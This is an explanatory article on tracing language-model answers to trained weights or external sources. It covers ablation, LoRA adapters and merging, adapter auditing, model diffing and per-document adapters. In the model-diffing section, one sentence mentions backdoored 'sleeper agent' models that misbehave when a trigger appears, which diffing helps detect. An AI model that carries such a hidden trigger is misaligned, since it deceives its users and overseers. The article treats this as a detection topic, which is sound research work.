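# Separating parametric and external knowledge so that a language model's answers can be traced to their source

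## What it means to attribute an answer to a knowledge source

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting one word fragment after another. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and on the text in its input. Both can contain facts. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France, and the input also includes a document with the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." The model answers "Paris", but it would almost certainly have done so without the document, since its training text mentions the fact many times. The answer alone therefore doesn't show whether the fact came from the document or the weights.

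In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested four models on questions such as "What is the capital of France?", paired with several kinds of document. The models typically answer "Paris" when the document correctly names the capital, and "Tokyo" when it falsely names Tokyo. They also typically answer "Paris" when the document is about the capital of Canada or about snow melting on hills. The answer is therefore the same whether the document contains it or is unrelated, a problem that Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) named in *The Attribution Blind Spot*.

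Parametric knowledge is what a model can state using only its trained weights. The base model is the model before anyone added the knowledge in question. External knowledge is stored outside the base model's weights, in a document, database, adapter or memory module. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the base weights stay frozen. Engineers can keep it separate or add it permanently to the base weights, which is called merging.

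*Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates external memory (the store) from contextual memory (the input and the temporary state that the model computes from it), but notes that researchers disagree about which of the two a retrieved document belongs to. This disagreement matters less for tracing answers, because an engineer can remove either kind of memory without changing the weights. Knowledge in the weights is harder to change, and *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) describes correcting it without the cost of retraining as a serious difficulty.

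### Support, cause and training data

The word "attribution" covers three different questions in this literature.

Attributing an answer to a source can mean identifying which source supports it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call this corroborative attribution. A source corroborates an answer if the answer appears in it word for word, paraphrases it, or follows logically from it. The test compares only the text of the answer with the text of the source, so the same answer from a different model would have the same supporting sources. An encyclopedia page about Paris supports the answer "Paris" even if the model was never trained on that page or given it as input.

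Attribution can also mean identifying which source caused the answer, which is called contributive attribution. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where the cause of an answer doesn't support it. A model misreads a fact in a document and writes something false. A search for support may find nothing, because no passage backs the false statement, but a search for causes should find the passage the model misread, which a person would need to fix the mistake. Below, "source attribution" always means identifying the cause.

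The remaining question, which training examples shaped the weights, is the subject of training-data attribution. Worledge and colleagues define it using a hypothetical second model, trained on everything except the example in question. One can compare the two models by their loss, which is roughly how improbable the original answer is under each, or by their outputs. Suppose the first model gives the Moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. The missing example contributed something if the second model answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if it answers "3,475,000 meters", which is the same distance. Training-data attribution is a large field of its own, and it explains how the weights came to hold a fact, whereas the problem with "Paris" is whether the weights supplied the answer at all. The hypothetical second model is still useful for defining unlearning, which means making a trained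 model behave as if it had never seen certain data. A model trained without those data is the natural standard for comparison.

One simple way to trace an answer to its source is to ask the model. Afendulev and colleagues did this, collecting source reports, the model's own statements of where its answers came from. On their main task, swapping or removing the document after the model had answered never changed the report. Copying in the internal state from another run, with the same question and answer but a different document, changed it in every eligible case. The report therefore depends on state left over from answering. Afendulev and colleagues leave open whether that state encodes that a usable document was available, that the model used one, or both, a distinction that is central to attribution.

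### Switching each source on and off

The usual way to identify a cause is to ask what would have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes the version that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1973, in which one event causally depends on another if both happened and the first would not have happened without the second. Ablation applies this test to a model by switching off one component, running the model again, and measuring how the output changes.

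With two sources there are four possible runs, and it takes all four to describe what the sources do. Here are invented figures for 100 questions, showing how many the model gets right in each run:

| | Document absent | Document present |
|---|---|---|
| Facts absent from the weights | 10 | 60 |
| Facts present in the weights | 50 | 70 |

With neither source the model scores 10, by lucky guesses. The document alone adds 50 to that, and the stored facts alone add 40. Once the facts are in the weights, however, the document adds only 20 (from 50 to 70), and once the document is there, the stored facts add only 10 (from 60 to 70). "How much does the document contribute?" therefore has two correct answers, 50 and 20. The difference between them is the interaction:

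(70 − 50) − (60 − 10) = −30

If the two effects simply added up, the run with both sources would score 10 + 50 + 40 = 100. It scores 70.

The other 30 may be redundant questions, which the model can answer from either source alone and which the sum therefore counts twice. They may also be cases of interference, where the model answers correctly with one source but wrongly when the other is added. Any mixture of the two that adds up to 30 fits the totals, leaving aside questions that need both sources at once. Telling the two apart requires checking each question individually. The model gets a redundant question wrong only when both sources are off, whereas it gets a question with interference right with one source and wrong with both.

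An irrelevant document may interfere with a model's use of its trained knowledge. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues on six models, in which the presence of a passage, relevant or not, led the models to disregard the trained answer in over 60% of cases. By contrast, in the experiments of Afendulev and colleagues, every model gave the expected answer and source report in at least 81% of its runs with an irrelevant fact. Their prompt told the models to fall back on their own knowledge if the document was irrelevant, which may explain the difference. Replacing a document with an irrelevant one can give different results from replacing it with an empty input.

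The effects of some sources do add up. The ContextCite method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues treats every sentence in the input as a separate source. It deletes random subsets of sentences, records how probable the original answer remains each time, and fits a linear formula that gives each sentence a weight, which serves as its attribution score. (The formula predicts the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), because a linear formula for the probability p itself could give values outside the range from 0 to 1.) In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, the input had 98 sentences, and two of them had most of the influence on the answer. Removing both had about the same effect as the sum of the effects of removing each alone. The method needed 32 random deletions for this, whereas testing every combination of sentences would have needed 2⁹⁸ runs. But the formula has no term for interaction, so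 its scores are easiest to trust where the sources don't overlap.

### The run that does not exist

The top row of the table is a problem because researchers can't delete a fact, such as the capital of France, from an ordinary model the way they can delete a document. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) sums up earlier work as showing that patterns spread over the network produce a fact together, and that no single parameter encodes it. Switching off all the weights would leave no model to question, so researchers use substitutes for deletion.

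One way to test where an answer comes from is to give the model a false document. If the document changes the answer from "Paris" to "Tokyo", then it controlled the answer in that run. Brink and colleagues object that such tests confuse where knowledge comes from with how a model settles a conflict. I think the objection holds even in this simple case, because a model that follows the false document may still have produced "Paris" from its weights when given a document that agreed with them. The result also depends on how plausible the false document is. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* reports that crudely swapping one name for another makes a passage implausible, while models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time.

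A closer substitute is a model that never trained on the fact. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, fine-tuned three open models on a collection of cybersecurity texts and compared each with its base model, with and without documents in the input, which covers all four combinations of training and input. They then built 1,987 questions, each with three passages from the fine-tuning texts and three from material left out of fine-tuning, and tested whether four attribution methods (ContextCite among them) could identify the passages already covered in fine-tuning. The best score was 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5. However, the methods output only one score per passage, so Trinh and colleagues had to add a rule to turn scores into source labels.

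Fine-tuning is only a stand-in for the original training, whose data the public cannot inspect. A base model may also already contain some of the "new" facts. Trinh and colleagues guarded against this second problem by scoring source separation only on questions that the base model got wrong and the fine-tuned model answered correctly without documents.

Brink and colleagues separate the two sources by selecting facts rather than changing the model. They took names from Wikipedia passages and tested, with three prompt formats, whether a model could supply each name without the passage. If it could, they deleted every mention of the name from the passage, so that only the weights could provide it. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so that only the text could provide it. Models of 7 to 8 billion parameters recalled roughly half of the names. Each resulting example isolates one source,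 but the method leaves out the case where both sources are available, which is the one ordinary users see.

The easiest substitute is to turn off retrieval, which selects entries from an external store and gives them to the model while it answers. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing the same questions with and without retrieval. The test without retrieval shows what the model can answer from its weights alone, so it fills the bottom left cell rather than the missing row. If the model still answers correctly, the store was not necessary for that answer.

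### When either source would do

Suppose a model that has learned the capital of France is also given a document containing that fact, and it answers "Paris". The answer stays the same if we remove the document, or if we keep the document and swap in a model that never learned the fact. By the simple counterfactual test, the answer depends on neither source, though at least one of them must have produced it.

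The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this problem with two assassins who both aim at a dictator. One fires, and the other holds back when he sees her pull the trigger. Her bullet kills the dictator, but the death does not depend on her shot, because the other assassin would have fired if she hadn't. This is called preemption. If both had fired and both bullets had struck, the death would have been overdetermined. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that the same problem misleads researchers who ablate one part of a neural network at a time, because parts with a duplicate seem to do nothing.

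The model may have copied "Paris" from the document without using the stored fact, recalled it from its weights without using the document, or drawn on both. All three possibilities give the same results in the four cells of the two-by-two design, so the design can show that the two sources are redundant but not which one the model used.

Trinh and colleagues give the example of a documentation page that correctly describes a command in an old version of a software library. If the model's weights already encode the fact, removing the page barely changes the answer, so the page's attribution score may fall to nearly zero, as an irrelevant page's would. A system that drops low-scoring passages would then discard the evidence a reader needs to check the answer.

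Mueller proposes ablating sources in combination, and injecting them as well as removing them. If a model that lacks the fact answers "Paris" when given the document, the document is sufficient, but this doesn't show which source produced the answer when both were available. Mueller also notes, however, that several causes of one effect inside a neural network usually add together, so each contributes measurably, and that he knew of no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. A document isn't quite the same as a part of the network, but his point is still a reason to record the probability of "Paris" as well as the word, since the probability may change when the word doesn't.

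Lewis himself dealt with preemption by looking at the steps between cause and effect. The bullet in mid-air depends on the woman who fired it, and no such step connects the man who held back to the death. In a language model, these steps are its internal states, and researchers now study how to use them to detect when a model has answered from memory even though it was given a document that supports the answer.

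### Four uses of separation

People want to keep knowledge in separate parts for four practical reasons, and each asks something different of a part.

Ablation is used to find out what one part of a system contributes, and it requires a way to turn that part off while the rest keeps working as before.

Debugging means tracing a fault to its origin. The fault must appear and disappear with one part, so that someone can repair or remove that part alone. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) describes an experiment that combined several adapters in one model, then tried adding back adapters that an earlier check had excluded. Adding one of these, which belonged to a different base model, lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by a further 22.2 percentage points. That adapter accounted for nearly all the damage that the check had prevented. The result comes from a single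 random seed and concerns a skill rather than a fact, but this kind of diagnosis becomes much harder once the parts are merged into one set of weights.

Auditing means showing someone else afterwards which source produced an answer, and it requires a record of what the model used. A log of retrieved documents is not enough, because storing knowledge separately does not guarantee that the model uses it separately. The document about France is a separate file and would appear in the log, but it may have had no effect on the answer.

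Updating means changing or deleting a piece of knowledge so that every answer that depends on it changes and all other answers stay the same. Redundancy causes the most trouble for deletion, because a fact deleted from a database may remain in the model's weights, where only unlearning would remove it. Zhang and colleagues propose judging editing and unlearning by three criteria together: whether the target is gone, whether neighbouring facts are intact, and whether the model still performs other tasks as well as before.

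## A fine-tuned adapter merged into the base weights

Knowledge added by an adapter is one of the easiest kinds to trace while the adapter is a separate file, because an engineer can run the model with and without it and compare the answers. But engineers often merge the adapter into the base weights before releasing the model, and the merged model has no separate part to switch off.

### How LoRA stores a change

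The commonest kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, which are grids of numbers. At each step it takes a list of numbers x, which represents the text so far, and multiplies it by a matrix W₀ to get a new list. Full fine-tuning can change every number in W₀. LoRA leaves W₀ as it is and trains two much thinner matrices, B and A. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) gives the adapted matrix as

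W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. Suppose W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 8, B and A together hold only 65,536 numbers, but their product BA is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so the computer can add it to W₀. The low rank limits the possible updates, because every column of BA has to be a mixture of the same eight columns of B. The engineer also chooses α, which sets the size of the update. Dividing by r keeps that size from depending much on the rank, according to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026).

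Training normally starts with B at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the base model. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) describes variants that start from a nonzero BA and replace W₀ with a "residual matrix" to compensate. Switching off such an adapter leaves the residual matrix in place of W₀, so measuring what the adapter contributed requires restoring the original W₀ first.

### What merging removes

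With an unmerged adapter, the model computes W₀x and (α/r)BAx separately and adds the results. To merge the adapter, an engineer calculates W = W₀ + (α/r)BA once and saves it, and the model then computes Wx. Both methods give the same output for every input, apart from rounding errors. Merging therefore only removes the option of turning the adapter off, and doesn't blend the new knowledge with the old any more thoroughly.

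A matrix with two rows and two columns is enough to show why nobody can put the switch back by studying the merged weights:

```
base  W₀ = | 1   0 |    update = | 0   0.5 |    merged  W = | 1   0.5 |
           | 0   1 |             | 0   0   |                | 0   1   |
```

The same merged matrix could have come from a base with 0.3 in the top right corner and an update of 0.2, or from a base with 0.7 and an update of −0.2. All of these updates have rank 1, so knowing that the adapter was low-rank doesn't help us choose among them. If an answer depends on the 0.5, we can't tell from the merged matrix whether that value came from the original training or the adapter.

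The adapter file is also ambiguous, but harmlessly, because different choices of A and B can give the same product. In the example, B could be the column (0.5, 0) and A the row (0, 1), or B could be (1, 0) and A (0, 0.5). *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) removes this ambiguity by converting every LoRA update to a standard form. It then trains a second network to predict from the adapter's weights what the adapter does and how well it performs, without running the base model. The paper reports strong results on collections of language and image adapters. An adapter that someone has kept can therefore be inspected on its own.

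Researchers can also switch off smaller pieces of an unmerged adapter. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) describes adapters for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small 24-layer model. The adapters were trained on Chinese instructions, English instructions, programming tasks and dialogue. For each piece of an adapter, such as its part in the early layers, the experimenters recorded the probability of the adapted model's top next word, intervened on the piece, and measured how much that probability changed. Their score is the absolute size of the change, so it measures how much a piece mattered to the prediction but not whether the piece made the word more or less likely.

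### Known parts with no fixed shares

Even an engineer who has kept separate copies of the base weights and the adapter may be unable to say how much each contributed to an answer, because a neural network applies a nonlinear function between matrix multiplications. A common one is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

Take the matrices above, add a ReLU, and feed in the list (−1, 2.5). The base turns the first number into −1, which the ReLU changes to 0. The update alone gives 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25, which the ReLU leaves alone. Together they give −1 + 1.25 = 0.25. The four runs for the first output are:

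| | Update off | Update on |
|---|---|---|
| Base off | 0 | 1.25 |
| Base on | 0 | 0.25 |

The base contributes 0 if we add it first and −1 if we add it second. The update contributes 1.25 if we add it first and 0.25 if we add it second. The interaction, calculated as in the earlier table of 100 questions, is (0.25 − 0) − (1.25 − 0) = −1. It comes entirely from the ReLU, because before the ReLU the two parts simply added. A real model has many layers with nonlinear functions like the ReLU between them, and an adapter in a late layer receives inputs that adapters in earlier layers have already changed.

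The adapter's contribution also depends on the question. With the input (−1, 0), the update in the example adds nothing. With (−1, 1), it adds 0.5 and brings the sum to −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the update changes the sum but not the output. Testing the adapter on one question therefore gives little information about its effect on another.

Only the bottom row of the table is of practical use for a language model, because an adapter can't write sentences without its base. Comparing the two cells in that row shows what the adapter changes when the base is present, which is usually enough for debugging. The comparison does not support a claim such as "the adapter supplied 30% of this answer".

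### When a merge can be undone

Anyone who has kept exact copies of the base and the adapter can undo a merge by deleting the merged file. If only one of the two remains, subtracting it from the merged weights recovers the other, up to rounding. W − W₀ gives the update, and W − (α/r)BA gives the base. If both are lost, the merged weights alone can't restore them, as the example with 0.3 and 0.2 shows.

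Summing several adapters makes recovery harder, because subtracting the base from the merged matrix gives only the total of their updates. A total of 0.5 could again be 0.3 from one adapter and 0.2 from another. *Merging LoRAs Like Playing LEGO* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2024) shows that the sum of two adapters exactly equals one larger adapter, made by putting the two B matrices side by side and stacking the two A matrices, and that shuffling the columns of B, and the rows of A to match, leaves the product unchanged. An engineer who stores the larger adapter can still switch off one source, but only with a record of which columns came from which adapter, because the order of the columns doesn't identify their source.

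Full fine-tuning in several stages causes a different problem. Suppose a company trains a model on medical texts and then on legal texts. If it saves only the base and final weights, it can calculate only the total change. If it also saves the weights between stages, it can calculate what each stage changed. But subtracting the medical change from the final weights doesn't produce a model trained only on legal texts, because the legal training started from weights that the medical training had already changed, and it might have changed the base weights differently. The company would have to train a model on legal texts alone to find out. The same is true of an adapter trained after another has been merged.

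### Several kinds of knowledge in the same weights

Before LoRA existed, *K-Adapter* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2020) described this problem in earlier methods, which retrained the whole model to add each new kind of knowledge. The model then tended to lose what it had learned before, and its "entangled representations" made the effect of each kind of knowledge hard to study.

To solve this, they froze RoBERTa, a language model with 355 million weights, and attached a separate network of about 42 million weights for each kind of knowledge. They trained one on facts, using 5.5 million Wikipedia sentences matched with entries in the database Wikidata, and the other on grammar. The two networks exchange no information. Unlike LoRA adapters, they have their own layers, so their weights can't be added to RoBERTa's matrices.

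With separate parts, Wang and colleagues could test every combination. On OpenEntity, a test in which the model decides what type of thing a name refers to, they report these scores out of 100:

| | No grammar adapter | Grammar adapter |
|---|---|---|
| No fact adapter | 76.23 | 76.89 |
| Fact adapter | 77.53 | 77.61 |

The fact adapter adds 1.30 points on its own but only 0.72 when the grammar adapter is present, so their gains overlap a little though they share no weights. Differences this small may be partly due to chance. An adapter with no prior training did slightly worse than plain RoBERTa, which is evidence that the gains came from the knowledge rather than from the extra weights.

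LoRA adapters share the same matrices, and this allows them to disturb one another. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Unraveling LoRA Interference*, give the arithmetic. Let h be the input to some layer when the model works on task 1. With two adapters merged (and the scaling factor left out), the layer computes

(W₀ + B₁A₁)h + B₂A₂h

The first term is what the model would have computed with the right adapter alone. The second comes from an adapter trained for something else, and it vanishes only if A₂h is zero. In the two-by-two example, A is the row (0, 1), so the update affects every input whose second number isn't zero. Real inputs vary in every direction, so A₂h generally can't be exactly zero. Zhang and Zhou therefore start training each adapter from the directions in which the other tasks' inputs vary least.

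The experiment used a RoBERTa model on eight language tasks. Separate adapters averaged 88.05. Summing all eight with a common scaling factor lowered the average to 70.04, and the score for judging whether a sentence is grammatical fell from 68.75 to 18.57. With the new starting points, the merged average was 76.59, so more than half of the loss remained.

This interference also occurs when eight adapters are stored separately but all switched on at once, because the model computes the same sum as it would from the merged weights. Separate storage helps only if the system can switch on just the adapter that a question needs. Choosing that adapter is harder when each one holds a single document.

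Some of the damage reported for merging comes from how people combine the adapter files. One shortcut is to average the B matrices and the A matrices separately, then multiply the averages. The product contains the terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which belong to neither adapter. Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the problem by averaging an adapter with a shuffled copy of itself. The copy computes the same function, so there was no conflicting knowledge, yet accuracy on one task (deciding whether a sentence answers a question) fell from 77.25% to 60.44%.

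In another experiment, two adapters shared a common core, and each had one extra rank, with the two ranks trained for different tasks. Averaging the extra ranks reduced the mean score on those tasks from 86.71 to 55.49. Keeping both ranks side by side reduced it only to 81.31.

Merging can also improve performance on a task. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, report that a small Gemma model scored 49.20 on a chemistry task with a single adapter and 59.10 after they merged adapters for physics, chemistry and biology. The gains soon level off. With one method that searches for good mixing weights, the score on competition mathematics rose from 11.82 with two adapters to 15.82 with four, but was 15.44 with ten. The chemistry gain complicates attribution as much as a loss would, because the merged model's answers can't be credited to the chemistry adapter alone.

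### Checking adapters before merging them

Before blaming interference, one should check that the adapters are sound. The experimenters in *Audit Before You Merge* worked with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion weights, and applied two checks to adapters from a public website. The adapter's configuration file had to name exactly this base model, and the update had to be larger than a minimum size. (They measured size by squaring every entry of the update, adding up the squares and taking the square root.)

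One adapter failed because its update was too small to change almost anything. The update had a size of 0.02, while those of the sound adapters ranged from about 1 to 17. Another was the adapter used earlier as a debugging example because it damaged the GSM8K score. Its web page listed it as suitable for Llama 3.1, but its configuration file listed the older Llama 3. When these two replaced two sound adapters, the drop in GSM8K score from merging four adapters grew from 9.2 to 21.7 percentage points. Researchers who skipped the check would have attributed the extra 12 points or so to interference.

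A brief test would not have exposed the wrong-base adapter. On ten short prompts, it matched the base model's most likely next word 80% of the time, compared with 60% to 80% for the sound adapters. The damage showed up only on long problems, so the line in the configuration file was the more reliable evidence. Updating the base model to a newer version can ruin an unchanged adapter, because each adapter is made for one exact version of its base.

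Such mismatches are common. The experimenters took 80 adapters from search results for two base models, and only six passed both checks. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 had configurations that listed a different base. Many of these probably work well with the listed base, so the figure should be read as the risk for a user who picks an adapter from search results without checking its configuration.

Merging four sound adapters lowered the score on GSM8K by 10.5 points and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, by 18.3. It's less clear that the adapters interfered with each other. Applied one at a time, the adapters for code, mathematics, general language and medicine changed the GSM8K score by −2.2, −4.7, −5.3 and +1.6 points. These changes add up to −10.6, almost exactly the loss from the merge. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the close match is partly luck, and matching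 totals can hide gains and losses on individual questions. But the simplest reading is that the loss came from the adapters' individual effects. Checking this requires testing each adapter alone, which is impossible once the separate files are gone.

The damage didn't grow in proportion to the size of the updates. Halving all four brought the score back to 70.5%, against 70.7% for the unmerged model, whereas a proportional effect would still have lowered it by about 5 points. An adapter's label was also a poor guide to its effect on the score. In a search over scaling factors on 200 practice problems, the best setting for the mathematics adapter was −0.5, which means subtracting half of it. On the full test, the combination of settings from this search scored 67.2%, better than plain merging but worse than using no adapters.

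Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates*, want to know which adapters will merge well before anyone has finished training them. They define retention as the share of an adapter's gain that survives the merge:

retention = (merged score − base score) / (adapter's score alone − base score)

If the base model scores 40, the adapter alone 60 and the merged model 55, the merged model keeps 15 of the adapter's 20-point gain, so retention is 75%. Retention can differ between two merged adapters, because a mathematics adapter may damage a safety adapter more than the reverse. The measure is unreliable for adapters that barely improve the score. In the audit, the mathematics adapter raised the score on a set of harder problems from 15.4% to 16.4%, with a standard error of 1.6 points. Dividing by a gain that small gives a meaningless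 number.

Tang and colleagues' predictor uses data from the first 10% of an adapter's training. It measures, among other things, whether two adapters push the weights in similar or opposite directions, and how much one disturbs the model's internal states on the other's tasks. It then recommends merging the adapter, scaling it, removing some of its layers, or keeping it separate. They report an average retention of 91.4%, compared with 70.5% for simple averaging, but these figures come from a simulator and small pilot runs, which they describe as a demonstration of the expected ranking of methods. The simulator is built to produce the conflicts that the predictor measures, so the methods still need to be compared on real adapters.

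### Does an adapter contain the knowledge it adds?

The base and the adapter do not literally hold the old and new knowledge separately, so tracing an answer takes more than finding which of the two matrices holds the fact. The split is still a natural way to describe them. *KG2QA* (2025), about a system that answers questions on communication standards, describes W₀ as the existing knowledge and (α/r)BA as the new.

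*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) presents a competing view, based on 18 models and 26 benchmarks, that adaptation brings out a capacity the pre-trained model already has. It finds that LoRA, full fine-tuning and examples placed in the input have partly the same effect on the model, which would explain why such a small update can be enough. This view also fits a finding in the survey *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* that models trained with LoRA to follow instructions stay closer to the base model's word predictions than fully fine-tuned ones do.

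There is also evidence that LoRA does more than turn existing settings up or down. *HEFT* (2025) cites 2024 work which found that LoRA creates "intruder dimensions", strong new directions in the adapted matrix that resemble none in the original, and linked them causally to the model's forgetting of its earlier training. These directions don't necessarily encode new facts, though, and most of the benchmarks in this debate measure skills rather than factual knowledge.

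For facts, a better test starts from questions that the base model gets wrong, a precaution Trinh and colleagues took. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) likewise counts a fact as known only if the model answers the question correctly. Suppose a company invents a product code and trains an adapter on it. If the model gives the code with the adapter but not without it, the adapter was necessary, and the base weights can't already have contained the code. If the fact were the capital of France, the adapter might only have made the model more likely to give an answer that the base weights already contained.

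An adapter stores a change to one particular base model, so even the product code is not in the adapter the way it would be in a document. The base still has to interpret the question, and the adapter's numbers have their intended effect only in combination with the base's. When the Llama 3 adapter was applied to a slightly different model, the same file became a source of noise.

An adapter may also add a fact without connecting it to other facts. *Position* (2025) analyses a simplified network with two adapters, each trained on one relation. If one holds "Anna works for Norvik" and the other "Norvik is based in Oslo", summing them does not let the network answer where Anna's employer is based. The added facts don't combine with facts stored for other names either. By this analysis, an adapter can correct the direct answer about a fact and leave answers that depend on it wrong. The proof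 covers only this network, and large models that write out their reasoning in steps have another way to join the two facts.

### The case for merging, and comparing models afterwards

Engineers have good reasons to merge an adapter. An unmerged adapter adds extra multiplications at every matrix it modifies, and *HEFT* lists avoiding this delay as a key practical advantage of merged LoRA. A merged model is also a single file that runs on software with no support for adapters. However, *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025) notes that keeping adapters separate lets operators swap them in and out, so one base model can serve many tasks. An organisation therefore has more reason to merge if it has one specialised model than if it has many.

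A company can run the merged file, with all the benefits of merging, and still archive the base and the adapter, along with a fingerprint of each (a short code calculated from the file's contents). *Audit Before You Merge* published such fingerprints for its adapters. An outside auditor could then add the parts together, check that the result matches the merged file, and rerun a disputed question without the adapter. The same precaution applies to edits that change a single fact in the weights.

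Sometimes the archive holds both the original model and the fine-tuned one, but nobody knows what the fine-tuning taught. Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones gives the exact change, but only as millions of numbers. *Memorization* (2025), a study of how Llama models memorise books, rebuilt 560 update matrices from one adapter and found the largest changes in the earliest layers. This shows where the weights changed but doesn't identify what the model learned.

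Model diffing compares the two models' internal states on the same text to try to recover the content. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) likens this method to tools that show programmers which lines of code changed between versions. The paper credits earlier comparisons with revealing the mechanisms behind "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears.

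One common tool, the crosscoder, learns a dictionary of concepts from the base and fine-tuned models at once. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) explains that each concept has one direction in the base model's internal states and another in the fine-tuned model's. If the base model's direction has zero length, the concept is new in the fine-tuned model. Standard crosscoders tend to be biased towards shared concepts, so they can miss new ones.

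Narrow fine-tuning, on a single topic or behaviour, is the hardest case for standard crosscoders and the most similar to adding a few facts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that this training leaves readable traces in the differences between the two models' internal states. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) redesigned the crosscoder to prioritise directions that differ between the models. They tested it on ten models with 1 to 9 billion weights, fine-tuned for the purpose, some of them on invented facts. The method found directions that caused the trained behaviour, did better than other methods based on learned dictionaries, and matched methods that don't use them.

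After an adapter is merged, a researcher can no longer turn it off to see whether an answer changes. Suppressing a direction that causes a behaviour can partly replace that check. This requires the original base model, and if several adapters were merged, the comparison with the base shows only their combined effect, not which adapter a direction came from. In these tests, the researchers also knew what the fine-tuning had planted, so they could recognise it when the method found it.

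## One adapter for each document

An adapter can hold a single document, and a system can merge it into the model for one answer and then discard the merged copy. The system keeps the adapter files, so an engineer can rerun any answer with one of them left out. *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Su, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of this kind, called Parametric RAG. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) usually means putting retrieved text into the model's input.

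### From a document to an adapter

Suppose a document contains the sentence "Norvik is based in Oslo", about the invented company from the earlier example. The language model rewrites the document in different words, then writes three questions about the document and their answers, such as "Where is Norvik based?" and "Oslo". Joining the rewritten document to each question and its answer gives three training texts.

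Su and colleagues added these steps because earlier research had found that a model can memorise a document and still fail to answer questions about it. In their tests, leaving out the questions lowered the scores more than leaving out the rewriting, and leaving out both lowered them the most.

They then trained a LoRA adapter of rank 2 on the three texts. The training covers every word of the text, so the adapter can also learn facts that the questions don't mention. The adapter changes only the feed-forward matrices, which researchers associate most closely with stored facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) supports this choice. In a small Qwen model, an adapter on these matrices stored far more than one of similar size on the attention matrices, which move information between words.

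For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, each document's adapter takes up 4.72 megabytes. Adapters for a million documents would take up almost 5 terabytes, far more than the text itself would.

### Answering a question

When a user asks a question, a search formula called BM25 ranks the documents by the words they share with it. The system takes the adapters of the top three and adds them to the base weights:

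W′ = W₀ + α(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₃A₃)

The model answers using W′, without the documents in its input. A new sum is computed for each question. On one benchmark, answering took 2.34 seconds plus 0.32 seconds to merge and load the adapters, compared with 3.03 seconds for ordinary retrieval.

These are the results for the 8-billion-weight Llama model on four sets of questions. The F1 score measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer, on a scale of 0 to 100.

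| | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | PopQA | ComplexWebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents in the input | 33.7 | 22.8 | 16.1 | 35.5 |
| Adapters | 39.3 | 35.6 | 24.1 | 45.4 |
| Both | 42.6 | 45.6 | 30.6 | 47.3 |
| Documents in the input, after practice | 40.6 | 40.1 | 38.7 | 50.7 |
| Adapters, after practice | 42.0 | 45.0 | 29.5 | 55.9 |

In the first three rows, adapters beat documents on every set, and using both is better still. (With a Llama model of 1 billion weights, ordinary retrieval beat the adapters on HotpotQA and ComplexWebQuestions.)

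The last two rows make this lead look less impressive. In these rows, the model, or the starting point for each adapter, was first trained on 600 sample questions and answers, none from the test. With this extra training, ordinary retrieval overtook the adapters that lacked it on all four sets. The training probably mainly taught the model to answer in the expected form, which the adapters had already partly learned from their own training questions. So some of the original lead came from practice in answering rather than from a better way of storing facts. When both methods have the extra training, the adapters lead on three sets out of four, by only 1.4 points on the first.

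The comparison also omits a run of the base model without documents or adapters. All four sets draw on widely known facts, so the model may have answered some questions from its base weights.

### What the separate files make traceable

The system can log which three adapters it loaded, and an engineer can leave one out and ask the question again. If the answer "Oslo" disappears without the Norvik adapter but remains when either of the others is removed, it depended on the Norvik adapter. Three adapters give eight combinations, so testing all of them takes about 20 seconds at the speeds above.

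Redundancy is still a problem if two of the three documents give Norvik's location. When the system also puts the documents in the input, the model gets every fact twice, once from an adapter and once from the text. This set-up scores best of the unpractised ones, but the duplication makes its answers the hardest to attribute.

Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, ran all four combinations of text and adapters. They divided long stories into chunks, trained an adapter on each chunk, and merged the three adapters that seemed most relevant to each question. With Llama 3.1 8B, the scores on NarrativeQA, which also measure overlap with a correct answer, were:

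| | Story not in the input | Story in the input |
|---|---|---|
| No adapters | 13.08 | 33.81 |
| Three merged adapters | 22.42 | 38.78 |

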